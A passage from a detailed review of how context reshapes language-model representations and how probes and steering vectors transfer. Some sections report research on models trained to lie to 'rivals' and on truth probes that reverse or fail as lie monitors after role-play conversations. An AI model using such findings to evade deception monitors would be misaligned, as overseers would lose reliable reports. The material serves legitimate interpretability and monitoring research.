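where r is the word's activation and τ₀ is the neutral prompt. A word at (3, 1) in the neutral prompt and (4, 3) in the prompt about feelings has a displacement of (1, 2).

Hu and colleagues computed displacements for about 1,000 words, scaled each one to length 1 and looked for the direction along which they varied most. That direction explained only 7.3–14.6% of the variance across four models and three depths. They concluded that no single vector can describe what a context does to words.

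That conclusion is right, but the figure does not rule out a large shared shift, because the analysis first subtracts the average displacement. If a thousand words all moved ten units north and then one unit each in a random direction, subtracting the average would remove the ten units, and no direction would stand out in what was left.

Another statistic in the paper suggests that the shared shift is in fact large. The mean squared angle between the displacements and their average direction was 0.43–0.75 square radians, or a typical angle of 38–50 degrees. Unrelated directions in a space with so many dimensions would be about 90 degrees apart. At 45 degrees, half of a displacement's squared length lies along the average direction, so the shared shift makes up very roughly 40–60% of the movement, measured by squared length. Some of the shared shift may come from the wording of the prompts,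 since the word follows a colon only in the neutral prompt.

The rest of the movement is partly related to properties of the word. Words with many close neighbors in an older set of word vectors moved less, relative to the length of their activations (correlations of −0.22 to −0.32). Concrete words such as "carpet" stayed closer to the average direction than abstract ones such as "belief" (−0.21 to −0.41). Both relationships appeared in all four models at all three depths, but even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 17% of the variation in rank. The correlation between concreteness and how far words moved was negative in early layers and positive in later ones.

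Context also moves words in similar ways across different models. Hu and colleagues tested this by using displacements in Qwen 2.5 7B to predict those in three other models. For example, if the displacement of "apple" in Qwen has a cosine of 0.8 with that of "pear" and 0.2 with that of "hammer", the predicted displacement of "apple" in Llama is the sum of Llama's displacements for "pear" and "hammer", weighted by 0.8 and 0.2. The actual calculation used 80% of the words to predict the other 20%. The predictions correlated with how far the held-out words moved and captured part of how each word's direction differed from the average. Predictions with shuffled weights did neither.

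### Whether relations stay fixed

Hu and colleagues use these results to propose an answer to an old puzzle about how concepts can be both stable and flexible. They argue that concepts are stable because the relations among them stay consistent, and flexible because context moves each one differently.

Their evidence for consistent relations comes from comparing models. They put the words into one context, made a table of similarities between all pairs of words in each of two models, and scored how well the two tables agreed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score stayed above 0.7 for most pairs of models at matching depths.

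However, two models can agree perfectly in every context even if the similarities between concepts change from one context to the next. For example, both models might place chicken closer to eagle than to cow in the neutral prompt, but closer to cow in the prompt about typical situations. To support a fixed similarity structure, Hu and colleagues would have to compare the tables for two contexts within one model, which they did not do.

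The displacements are evidence against a completely fixed structure. When context moves two words, the difference between their vectors changes by the difference between their displacements. If around half of each displacement is particular to the word, many of the differences between word vectors must change. Whether these changes give words new neighbors depends on how long the displacements are compared with the gaps between words.

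The tables are also symmetric, so even a comparison across contexts could not show whether similarity depends on the order of the words.

### Questions that change the weights

Better evidence of reweighting comes from models that process images together with text. The 2026 paper *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models* compares the internal vectors of 36 images under prompts about an object's shape and prompts about its color. It reports that asking about shape raised the cosine similarity between objects of the same shape, and asking about color did the same for objects of the same color. The prompt specifies the respect in which to compare things, as the labels "int" and "str" do for numbers.

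Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2026), in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment*, tried to capture context effects without an instruction. They kept the vectors from image models fixed and trained a small network to turn a context image into a matrix A. The similarity of images i and j is then xᵢ·Axⱼ, a reweighted dot product that is still symmetric. In one example, the model has to pick the odd one out from images of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. Without context, it groups the two vehicles and picks the dog. When the context image is a deer, it groups the two pictures with animals and picks the canoe, as people did. Across the whole dataset, adding context improved predictions of human choices by up to 15%.

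The result is weaker evidence of a context effect than it seems. People saw a central image surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. They never picked an odd one out. Born and colleagues later treated the central image as the context and an unchosen image as the odd one out. A fixed measure of similarity to the deer might therefore predict the same answers, with no change in how similar the dog and the cart are to each other. The comparison does not test this possibility, because the models without context were not given the central image.

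### Words that take on the layout of a graph

A prompt can also give words new neighbors without mentioning similarity. Core Francisco Park (not the Kiho Park of the causal inner product), Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", on a four-by-four grid. The model was given only a random walk, a long list of words in which each word is next to the previous one on the grid, and had to predict the next word.

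At several points in the list, the researchers averaged each word's recent activations in Llama 3.1 8B and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they differed most. After 1,400 words, the plot showed a recognizable grid. The squared distances between adjacent words reached their minimum shortly before the model's predictions began to improve rapidly. Larger grids needed longer lists. In a repeat of the experiment, the model gave about 90% of its probability to valid next words after about 1,000 words.

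Context rearranges a model's representations of words, at least when the words aren't strongly connected. It can also separate related words. When researchers arranged words in a ring with "apple" and "orange" far apart, the model's representations of the two were close together in layer 6 but on nearly opposite sides of the ring by layer 26.

Stronger prior meanings persisted in another test, which arranged the days of the week in a ring in scrambled order. The two directions with the most variation still showed the usual order of the days, and the new order appeared in the third and fourth directions. With enough context, the model's predictions nevertheless followed the new order.

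Words can move separately and still keep their old neighbors. Suppose the usual ring of days has a radius of 2 and the new ring, in separate dimensions, has a radius of 1. The new order puts Monday next to Thursday and three steps from Tuesday. The distance from Monday to Tuesday grows from 1.7 to 2.6, but the distance from Monday to Thursday is 4.0, so Tuesday is still closer. In this example, Thursday would be closer only if the new ring were larger than the old one.

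### Where the grid comes from

Park, Lee and colleagues suggested that the model works out the structure of the graph and uses it to predict the next word. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, proposed a simpler explanation, in which some attention heads copy information from the previous word into the current one, and others find earlier occurrences of the current word and predict whatever followed it. Every word that has followed "apple" is a neighbor of "apple", so the model can make valid predictions this way without working out the graph's structure.

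The copying could also produce the map. Suppose ten words in a ring each start with a random vector of length 1. Random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so the cosines between them are all near 0. Adding the average of its two neighbors' original vectors to each word's vector raises the cosine to about 0.67 for neighbors and 0.17 for words two steps apart, while the rest stay near 0. Arditi did the same with 16 random vectors on a grid, and one round of mixing made the grid visible.

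Switching off attention heads supported this account. Without the 32 heads that most consistently attend to the previous word, the grid lost its shape and accuracy fell from about 90% to 30%. Without the 32 that best find earlier occurrences of a word, the grid remained but accuracy still fell to about 40%, so the grid alone is not enough for good predictions. Arditi acknowledges that copying alone does not explain why the grid takes so many words to appear. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) reports evidence that the model both infers the structure and copies earlier pairs.

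The cosines between the words change under either explanation. But if copying is responsible, a high cosine between "apple" and "sand" may indicate only that the two words recently appeared side by side. This is the same problem as with "coffee" and "cup", but the association comes from the prompt instead of the training data.

Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, tested whether models can use the new layout for anything else. They found the same geometry in Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models. After the random walk, they showed the models examples of a rule such as "give the word two steps down" and tested them on a new word. Accuracy was only about 40% on the four-by-four grid. When the prompt listed every word's coordinates instead, some models scored above 75%, so the rule was not too hard for them. Lepori and colleagues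 concluded that the new representations are largely inert. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026), a later paper that uses the same two-step task, reports that demonstrations can get models to use these representations.

Results from random walks may not carry over to ordinary text or to other tasks. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) found that context changes the geometry of Gemma 2 models differently depending on the task. Successive activations formed straighter paths in natural text and grid walks, but not consistently in tasks with a few worked examples.

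### Rules that override the usual order

A stated rule can have a stronger effect than a long list of examples. In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) told models that the usual calendar no longer applied and gave them a scrambled order for the days, months or hours. For each item, they averaged the activation at the end of many differently worded prompts that mentioned it, then subtracted the overall average to remove any shared shift. The table shows how well the distances between items in Gemma 31B matched each order, as rank correlations averaged over ten scrambles.

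| Order | Days | Months | Clock hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in the prompt | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Usual | −0.03 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

Without a rule, the match with the usual order was about 0.6–0.8, so the rule replaced one order of similarity with another. The stated order also appeared when the prompt only mentioned a day or told a short story about it. This is the clearest evidence so far that context can reorder neighbors inside a language model, but the effect appeared only in capable models. The days stayed in their usual order in Qwen 9B, and the new order did not form in Llama 3.1 8B.

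This last failure may help explain why the usual week persisted in the random-walk experiment, which also used Llama 3.1 8B. The result also depends on where the activations are measured. Even in Gemma 31B, activations at the day's own token still followed the usual week, and the stated order appeared only by the end of the sentence. The activation there represents the whole prompt, including how the model is about to use the day. Comparing the vectors for "Monday" and "Tuesday" at the words themselves would therefore have missed the change.

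David and Fomin also observed a nearly pure shared shift. They assigned unrelated nouns to positions in an invented family tree and asked 36 kinds of question about them. Changing the question moved the whole tree, but the nouns largely kept their arrangement. The question accounted for 97% of the variation in position. In these experiments, the rule determined the order of similarity, while the question mostly moved everything together.

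A reversal can also be limited to certain topics. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* that true and false answers about the topic under discussion can change places along a factuality direction while answers to unrelated questions keep their positions. Reweighting that direction would have affected both sets of answers.

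### A test of diagnosticity in activations

None of these experiments tests Tversky's claim that the other objects in a set change similarity without any instruction. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published such a test on a language model's activations. The human experiments with Austria, Sweden and Hungary suggest a design:

1. Ask the model to sort two sets of four countries into groups. Both sets contain Austria, Sweden and Hungary, and the fourth country is Poland in one and Norway in the other. Keep only cases in which the swap changes the sorting.
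2. In a new prompt, list the four countries in random order and add "Consider Austria." Record the activation at this second mention. Do the same for Sweden, for Hungary and for several dozen countries that are not on the list, each in its own prompt.
3. For each list, subtract the average activation of all these countries to remove the shared shift.
4. Subtract the cosine of Austria and Hungary from the cosine of Austria and Sweden, and compare the result for the two lists.

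Suppose that Austria's cosine similarity is 0.30 with Sweden and 0.25 with Hungary when the list includes Poland, but 0.24 with Sweden and 0.32 with Hungary when it includes Norway. Subtracting Hungary's cosine from Sweden's gives +0.05 in the first case and −0.08 in the second, so the order of similarity reverses in the direction Tversky predicted.

The second mention is necessary because a next-token model computes each activation only from earlier text. If Austria came first on the list and the researchers recorded its activation there, swapping Poland for Norway later in the list could not change that activation.

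The model does not choose between countries in steps 2 to 4, so substitution cannot explain a change, but copying could. If attention carries more of Poland's vector into Hungary's than into Austria's, Hungary may move away from Austria even though no feature has become more useful for sorting. To test this, researchers could add countries that are as similar to Hungary as Poland is but leave the sorting unchanged. Copying would produce the same effect with these countries, while diagnosticity would produce a smaller effect or none.

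Countries not on the list would help distinguish reweighting from rearrangement. If adding Poland gives politics more weight throughout the space, unlisted countries with different political systems should also move apart. If only the listed countries move, the change is a rearrangement.

Countries may not be the best test words, because Evers and Lakens found no reliable change in how people ranked them. A model whose activations showed no effect could therefore be behaving just as people do. Black, white and red are a better starting point, since adding red did change people's ratings. If the model behaves as people do, adding red to the list should raise the cosine similarity between black and white more than it does for other pairs of words.

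Armendariz, Purver and colleagues (2019), in *CoSimLex*, collected human similarity ratings for pairs of words that appeared together in a short text. *Evaluation of contextual embeddings on less-resourced languages* (2021) describes the English part, which has 340 pairs with two texts each, and a score for how well a model predicts the change in ratings from one text to the other. The score would show whether activations move in the same direction as human judgments when the context changes. A good score would not be evidence of diagnosticity, because a new text can change the sense of a word as well as the things people compare it with.

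## Probes and steering vectors tested in new contexts

Probes and steering vectors can keep working when context changes which concepts are close together, because they do not rely on distances between concepts. But a direction found in one set of texts has to keep its meaning when it is used on others. Recent experiments show that directions often fail to do so, though usually not in the way Tversky's critique would suggest.

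### A factuality probe during a conversation

Lampinen and colleagues tracked factuality in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight chat model from Google. They used yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", balanced so that "yes" was correct as often as "no". For each question, they gave the model both answers in turn and recorded its activation at the word "Yes" or "No". They trained a linear probe to separate correct answers from incorrect ones. Because the questions were balanced, the probe could not succeed just by detecting the word "yes".

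They summarized the results with a margin score. For each question, they subtracted the probe's score for the incorrect answer from its score for the correct one, and added up the differences. If the probe gives 3 to the correct answer, "no", and −2 to "yes" for the question about sound, that question contributes 5, or −5 if the scores are swapped. A negative total means the probe scored the incorrect answers higher overall.

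The margin on new questions was clearly positive when the context contained nothing else. The researchers then added a short exchange in which a user announces that it is "opposite day" and asks for reversed answers, followed by two examples. The margin shrank after the announcement and became negative after the examples. A similar probe for ethical answers also reversed, and both reversals appeared in another model, Qwen3 14B.

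A simple explanation is that every correct answer in the training set was also the answer a helpful assistant should give, so the probe could have learned either property. The two properties differ under the opposite-day prompt. Lampinen and colleagues recognized this and trained a second probe on questions with and without that prompt, labeling the answers by their truth in both cases.

They tested the second probe on two long conversations, which they replayed as though Gemma had taken part in them. In one, a model discusses whether it is conscious. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. The margin stayed positive for general questions but became negative for questions about the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences). Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way. The table shows how often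 Gemma answered correctly.

| Questions | No context | After opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The researchers counted denials of consciousness as correct, which is debatable, so the chakras conversation is the clearer case.

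The readings changed with the role the model was playing. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, the readings swung back and forth as one side claimed to be conscious and the other denied it. When the researchers ended the chakras conversation by having the model criticize its earlier statements, the margin moved partway back but stayed below zero. Stories had much less effect. When the model wrote a science-fiction story at a user's request about a language model that becomes conscious, the readings shifted only a little, although the subject was the same as in the consciousness conversation.

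The reversal was weaker in Gemma 3 12B than in the 27B model, and nearly absent in the 4B model. Choosing another layer of the 27B model did not avoid the reversal, which appeared in nearly every layer where the probe could detect factuality at all. The main limitation is the small number of conversations.

The effect of steering also depended on the stage of the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues found a direction, at the token just before the answer, that predicts whether the correct answer is "yes". Adding this direction made the model more likely to answer "yes" to questions about chakras when there was no prior conversation, but more likely to answer "no" after the chakras conversation. The consciousness conversation did not cause this reversal. This direction comes from a different token than the factuality probe, so the test does not show whether the probe's own direction influences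 the model's answers.

### A changed meaning or a wrong label

These reversals may mean that the direction represented factuality at first and something else later, or that it never represented factuality and the researchers mislabeled it.

A wrong label can make a direction with a constant meaning look unstable. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026), the researchers gave models two facts, such as that Ruby eats the tuna and Simon eats the guava, followed by a question about one of them. They subtracted the activation for the question about Ruby from the activation for the question about Simon, and averaged this difference over several sets of names. The average difference kept its direction when they changed the names, but nearly reversed when they swapped the order of the two facts, with cosines between −0.82 and −0.93 in three models. The direction represents which fact came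 first, much as the "my stone" direction in the Othello model represents whose stone it is. If it were labeled "Simon, not Ruby", its meaning would seem to change when the facts were swapped.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies the same problem for truth. In its experiments, a model receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it honestly to an ally and falsely to a rival. With allies, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on allies cannot be said to detect one rather than the other.

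Suppose that an activation has two entries, the first for the true bit and the second for the prescribed answer, and that each entry is 1 for a bit of 1 and −1 for a bit of 0. With allies, the activations are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and probes with weights (1, 0) and (0.2, 0.8) both separate them perfectly. With a rival and a true bit of 1, the activation is (1, −1). The first probe still gives 1, but the second gives −0.6, so it ranks the bits backwards even though the activation still contains the true bit.

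Jayabahu measured the probes by AUROC, the probability that a random example with the property scores higher than a random one without it. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 0 is a perfectly reversed ranking. He used rewards to train Gemma 2 9B until it lied to rivals every time. At the last layer, probes trained on allies averaged 0.006 on rivals, while probes trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000. The truth could still be read from the model, although the near-zero score could easily have led a researcher to conclude that the model had hidden or lost it.

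The second kind of probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison isn't entirely fair. The prompt also states the secret bit, so the probe may be reading a copy of it. In another version, an instructed Gemma model had to infer the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. A probe trained on both roles was at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in later layers, which is evidence against copying. But no model lied reliably in that version.

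Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, trained probes on affirmative statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia". In layers 4 to 10 of Llama 3.1 8B, the probes almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. In the middle layers, they ranked them correctly. An affirmative statement of this kind is true when the city belongs to the country, so an early-layer probe could succeed on these statements by detecting that match rather than truth.

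The first reversal that Lampinen and colleagues found, on opposite day, fits this pattern. The probe's training set was confounded, as they suspected. The second probe's reversal is harder to classify, because that probe's training data did separate truth from the answer the prompt called for.

However, those data did not separate truth from what the character in the conversation treats as true. On opposite day, the character knows the correct answer and inverts it. In the chakras conversation, the character claims that chakras have spiritual power. A probe that measures what the current character treats as true would fit both kinds of training data. Its readings would stay the same on general questions and reverse on questions about chakras. They would also shift with each side of the argument about consciousness and change little after a story. Wrongly labeling the probe as a measure of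 truth therefore explains the results at least as well as a change in the probe's meaning does.

One way to decide between the two would be to train a probe on many role-played conversations, with answers labeled by truth, and test it on new ones. If it worked, the model would have a stable factuality direction that the earlier probes had missed. The existing evidence is mixed:

- *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports that a lie-detection probe for Gemma 3 27B scored 0.945 out of 1 on average across 15 role-played personas, such as a flat-earther and an astrologer. Role-play therefore does not defeat every probe.
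- *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) compares falsehoods that people of an era believed with ones they did not. A probe that separates the two was nearly perpendicular to a truth probe, so a model may represent truth and endorsement separately.
- *Not One Belief* (2026) follows a probe that researchers trained on the first turn of a conversation. In Qwen 2.5 7B, its readings moved with the answer that the model kept after the user spoke again.
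- Jayabahu took a probe that worked for both allies and rivals when the prompt stated the bit and applied it to the version where the model had to infer the bit. In one model it scored 0.282, while a newly trained probe reached 1.000.

The last result is the best evidence that constancy can fail even after researchers remove the obvious confound, because truth was readable in both versions but the old probe did not transfer. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) summarizes one proposal, that models have a range of truth directions, some general and others domain-specific.

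Training a new probe for each condition can itself produce a reversal. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 different instructions about rivals and trained a probe on allies under each one. These probes scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rivals. A single probe trained under another instruction scored between 0.875 and 1.000 across all 14. Under one instruction, the new probe scored 0.080 on rivals and the single probe scored 0.986 on the same rivals, although both were perfect on allies. This problem does not affect the result with the chakras conversation, because Lampinen and colleagues used the same probe throughout.

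Some probes keep working during conversations. *Don't Ask* (2026) tested probes for wellbeing, interest, focus and impulsivity in eight models. On turns 2 to 10, the probes still separated high from low levels of each state in the expected direction in all 32 combinations of model and state, and the difference was significant in 31.

These failures resemble the psychological critique only loosely. In both, what comes before an item changes how it is read. But in Tversky's theory, context changes how much a feature counts, and the weights are never negative, so a lower weight on factuality could reduce the margin to zero but not below it. Reversed readings suggest instead that the probe was tracking some other property or that the new context was unlike anything in its training data.

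### The best probe is not the best steering vector

Even in a single context, the direction that reads a concept best may not be the one that changes it most. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested a whole family of directions between a typical probe and a typical steering vector:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ, scaled to length 1

Δμ, the mean difference, is the average activation of texts with the concept minus the average activation of texts without it. Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each group, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the formula gives a discriminant, which avoids directions in which texts in the same group differ a lot, and when λ is large, only the mean difference remains.

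In the toy model of cat and happy, suppose that one group of texts has one unit of happy and the other has none, while the amount of cat varies in both groups with a variance of 4. The mean difference is then (1, 1). For λ = 0.04, 4 and 400, the formula gives directions proportional to (0.01, 1), (0.5, 1) and (0.99, 1). As λ increases, the direction therefore moves from near happy's probe weights, (0, 1), to near its steering vector, (1, 1).

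Stronger steering usually has a larger effect on the target concept but also on the rest of the model's output. To compare directions fairly, Sadeghi and Becker chose steering strengths that changed the model's next-token probabilities on neutral sentences by the same small amount. They tested truthfulness and sentiment in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B.

In all six combinations of model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing was. The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96–0.98, compared with 0.60–0.89 for the mean difference. The same order held in 59 of 60 cases when the researchers repeated the comparison at ten layers in each model.

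How much this matters depends on the concept. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe's direction had only 21–64% of the effect of steering with the mean difference. For sentiment, the best probe's direction worked about as well as the mean difference, and an intermediate direction worked 27–56% better. But that gain shrank or disappeared when the researchers used matching texts for probing and steering, so it may come from the choice of texts.

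This follows from the difference between reading an activation and changing it, not from a context effect or a distribution shift. In theory, a covariance matrix can convert the discriminant back into the mean difference, much as the causal inner product converts probes into steering vectors at the output layer.

The difference between probes and steering vectors also matters when researchers move a direction from one model to another. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit a linear map from model A's activations to model B's, and another from B's to A's. A steering vector is a difference between activations, so the forward map converts it from A to B. A probe from A must be applied to B's activations, so the transpose of the reverse map converts it.

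For example, suppose that B stores (x − y, y) wherever A stores (x, y), so the text at (3, 1) in A is at (2, 1) in B. Cat's probe weights, (1, −1), give 2 for this text in A. The correct rule changes the weights to (1, 0), which also give 2 in B. The rule for steering vectors would change them to (2, −1), which incorrectly give 3.

When each was transferred with the appropriate rule, probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe, and mean differences kept 44–93% of the steering effect. The mean differences did worse than the probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. This suggests that the way to read a concept varies less between models than the way to change it. However, all 12 comparisons use the same three models, and nine were inconclusive by the thresholds Sadeghi and Becker set in advance. AUROC also has a ceiling, which favors the probes. On a scale without one,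 the probes did better in nine comparisons instead of 11.

### Why some steering vectors fail

Steering vectors can also fail on questions just like those that produced them. In his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Joschka Braun tested 36 behaviors in Llama 2 7B Chat. One was a preference for immediate rewards, such as choosing $10 now over $100 in a week. He computed each behavior's steering vector by taking the difference between the activations for two possible answers to each of 250 questions, then averaging those differences.

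On average across behaviors, steering moved the model's answers in the intended direction. But it made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the test questions, and this share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the behavior.

Two measurements predicted which behaviors would be hard to steer. Both correlated significantly across the 36 behaviors with the size of the steering effect and with the share of questions on which it backfired:

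- Directional agreement is the average cosine between the steering vector and the individual differences that went into it.
- Separability is the gap between the two groups of activations along the steering vector, divided by their spread.

Suppose one question gives the difference (1, 2) and another gives (1, −2). The second entries cancel, so the average is (1, 0). Each difference is about 2.2 times as long as the average, and its cosine with the average is only 0.45. The individual differences were about twice as long as the steering vector for the behaviors that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long for the hardest. If the differences for a behavior have similar lengths, their average cosine with the steering vector is about 0.5 for the easiest behaviors and less than 0.25 for the hardest.

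Seven ways of writing the training prompts gave similar results, and none stopped steering from backfiring. Steering backfired on 9.5–22.5% of questions for the six easiest behaviors, depending on the type of prompt, and on about half for the six hardest.

The thesis also reports that trained classifiers could separate the two groups of activations even for the least steerable behaviors. This result adds little, because the thesis tested each classifier on the same 1,000 examples used to train it, and a linear classifier can almost always separate 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions.

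Steering vectors from different types of prompt had cosines as low as 0.07, yet their effectiveness was correlated across behaviors. A low cosine between two steering vectors is therefore weak evidence that they have different effects. The effects of the tested vectors were not identical, though, since some worked on different individual questions.

Braun's explanation is that a single direction approximates some behaviors poorly. This is a failure of constancy, because the step from one answer to the other differs between questions, just as the step from one day to the next changes direction when the days of the week lie on a circle. It somewhat resembles context dependence, but it can occur without a change of context or a judgment of similarity. The evidence is correlational and comes from one older model and multiple-choice questions. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding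 (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, expect the findings to extend to other methods that add a fixed vector, but not necessarily to more flexible ones.

Other steering failures have more familiar causes. Tan, Chanin and Lynch (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that steering vectors for several concepts stopped working well after reasonable changes to the prompt, a form of distribution shift. They also found that steering worked better on some questions than others partly because of spurious biases, such as a model's preference for the answer token "A" over "B".

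### Letting the steering strength depend on the activation

If some texts need more steering than others, a fixed strength will be too weak for some and too strong for others. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, kept a fixed direction d at each layer but computed the strength from the activation h:

h + (c·h + b)d

The vector c and the number b are learned, while the direction d comes from a probe. In the toy model, let d be happy's vector, (1, 1), and let c = (0, −1) and b = 3. The text at (3, 1) has one unit of happy, so the strength is 3 − 1 = 2 and steering moves the text to (5, 3). A text that already has three units gets a strength of zero, so c works as a probe that sets how much to steer.

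The researchers compared this with a fixed strength on 11 tasks and four models, using only ten example completions per task to set the strength. With their preferred kind of probe, average accuracy rose from 51–74% to 59–88%, depending on the model. The gains varied widely between tasks:

| Task | Fixed strength | Contextual strength |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding repetition | 58.5% | 93.8% |
| Step-by-step mathematics | 42.0% | 76.0% |
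| Translation into Chinese and French | 43.3% | 65.0% |
| Positive sentiment | 86.0% | 87.5% |
| Overly complex vocabulary | 81.8% | 77.0% |

A fixed vector was already good enough for sentiment and style, but tasks that require different behavior at different points in a text gained much more.

Letting context set the steering strength resembles spatial models of similarity in which context sets the weight of each dimension. The results suggest that some steering failures come from using the same strength in every context, even when the direction is suitable. But with the learned strength, even random directions reached 47–72% average accuracy, compared with 23–36% at a fixed strength. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that the direction represents the intended behavior.

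Hsu and colleagues also tested whether directions that steer well can detect concepts. They compared their method with LoRA and ReFT, two fine-tuning methods that each learn their own direction. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. The steering figures leave out one task, on overcoming refusals, and the monitoring figures are averages over all layers.

| Source of the direction | Steering accuracy | Monitoring accuracy |
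|---|---|---|
| Probe, with contextual strength | 83.5% | 95.1% |
| LoRA | 82.9% | 71.9% |
| ReFT | 73.7% | 68.8% |
| Random | – | 66.5% |

LoRA steered almost as well as the probe's direction, but its direction was only slightly better than a random one for monitoring. The researchers tested the direction that LoRA adds to the activation, while a separate learned vector determines how much to add. The poor monitoring result has the same cause as the failure that Sadeghi and Becker found, and has nothing to do with context.

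### Monitoring truthfulness

Developers would like to use truth probes to detect when a model is lying or wrong, but such a monitor could fail without warning. In the chakras conversation, the model answered every question about chakras incorrectly, and the probe ranked incorrect answers as more factual than correct ones. A monitor that flagged answers the probe rated as non-factual would have missed the model's incorrect answers.

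Simple factual questions would not have revealed the problem, because the monitor's readings on general facts were still correct. The test questions have to be about the subject under discussion, and someone has to know the right answers, so this kind of test can't be used for claims that nobody can check independently.

A low reading can also mislead. Jayabahu's results show that one probe can score near zero while another recovers the truth perfectly from the same activations. He recommends training probes on both honest and deceptive examples, and reporting the results of one unchanged probe alongside those of newly trained ones. But developers may have no labeled examples of deception from a model that they haven't yet observed deceiving anyone.

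He also recommends measuring a model's lying rate separately for each true answer. In his experiments, two models each gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret bit was. Their answers were false about half the time, so they looked like occasional liars. A probe that failed to predict such "lies" would not necessarily be a bad truth probe.

The threshold for an alarm may also need to change with the format of the text. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* reports that a truth probe trained on plain text kept its direction when researchers put similar statements into a chat format, but its scores shifted up or down together. A fixed threshold could produce many false alarms or miss many lies, even if the probe still ranked true statements above false ones.

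A direction that is good for monitoring a model does not necessarily provide a way to correct it. In Jayabahu's main experiment, one direction read the secret bit perfectly, but adding it made at most 2 of 1,000 lies truthful at any strength he tested. Sadeghi and Becker had more success steering models toward "unknown" with the mean difference in activations between questions a model could not answer and questions it could. Steering raised the share of wrong answers that became "I don't know" or similar by 18–44 percentage points for answers the model rarely repeated when asked again, but by only 2–5 points for answers it gave nearly every time.

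## Neural networks that compare sets of features

A language model's output layer scores each token with a dot product, and the last layer of most image classifiers works the same way. Doumbouya, Manning and Jurafsky (2026), in *Tversky Neural Networks*, replaced these dot products with Tversky's contrast model, which rewards shared features and penalizes distinctive ones. *Learning Tversky Similarity* had already proposed a way to learn a related measure for images. The newer method is more general because its layer can replace a linear layer almost anywhere in a network.

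### From vectors to sets

A Tversky layer stores a bank of feature vectors and one prototype vector for each possible output, such as a bird species or a token. It compares an input with each prototype as follows:

1. An object contains a feature if the dot product of the object's vector and the feature vector is positive. The size of the dot product is the feature's strength in that object.
2. To measure what the input and the prototype share, the layer takes the features that both contain, combines the two strengths of each feature, for example by multiplying them or taking the smaller one, and adds up the results.
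3. To measure what only one of them has, it adds up the strengths of the features that the other lacks. An alternative rule penalizes differences in strength.
4. The score is θ times the shared total, minus α times the input's distinctive total, minus β times the prototype's distinctive total.

Training adjusts the features, the prototypes and the three weights together. In a language model, the prototypes replace the unembedding vectors. The input is always the subject of the comparison and the prototype the referent.

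Doumbouya and colleagues show that one such layer can compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A linear layer can't do this, because the difference between its scores for "1" and "0" would have to be positive at (1, 0) and (0, 1) and negative at (0, 0) and (1, 1). That difference is a linear function plus a constant, so its values at the first two points must have the same sum as its values at the other two.

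An example Tversky layer has the features (1, −2) and (−2, 1). Its prototype for "1" is (−1, −1), which contains both features, each with a strength of 1, and its prototype for "0" is (1, 1), which contains neither. When an input and a prototype share a feature, the layer multiplies the feature's strengths in the two. The weights are θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.2.

| Input | Features it contains | Score for "1" | Score for "0" |
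|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | None | −0.4 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, −2) | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| (0, 1) | (−2, 1) | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| (1, 1) | None | −0.4 | 0 |

The higher score is correct in every row. This depends on the cutoff at zero, which makes the layer non-linear, and not on the asymmetry, since the layer still gets all four cases right when α and β are both 0.35. Training does not always find a solution, and the best combination of rules found one in 53% of runs.

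### Results on birds and text

Doumbouya and colleagues replaced the last layer of ResNet-50, a standard image network, and trained the network to identify bird species in the NABirds dataset. They published results in 2025 and revised results in 2026. In the "frozen" condition, they trained only the last layer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | Linear, 2025 | Tversky, 2025 | Linear, 2026 | Tversky, 2026 |
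|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, frozen | 36.0 | 44.9 | 40.3 | 38.7 |
| Pretrained, fully fine-tuned | 83.6 | 83.7 | 82.4 | 83.0 |
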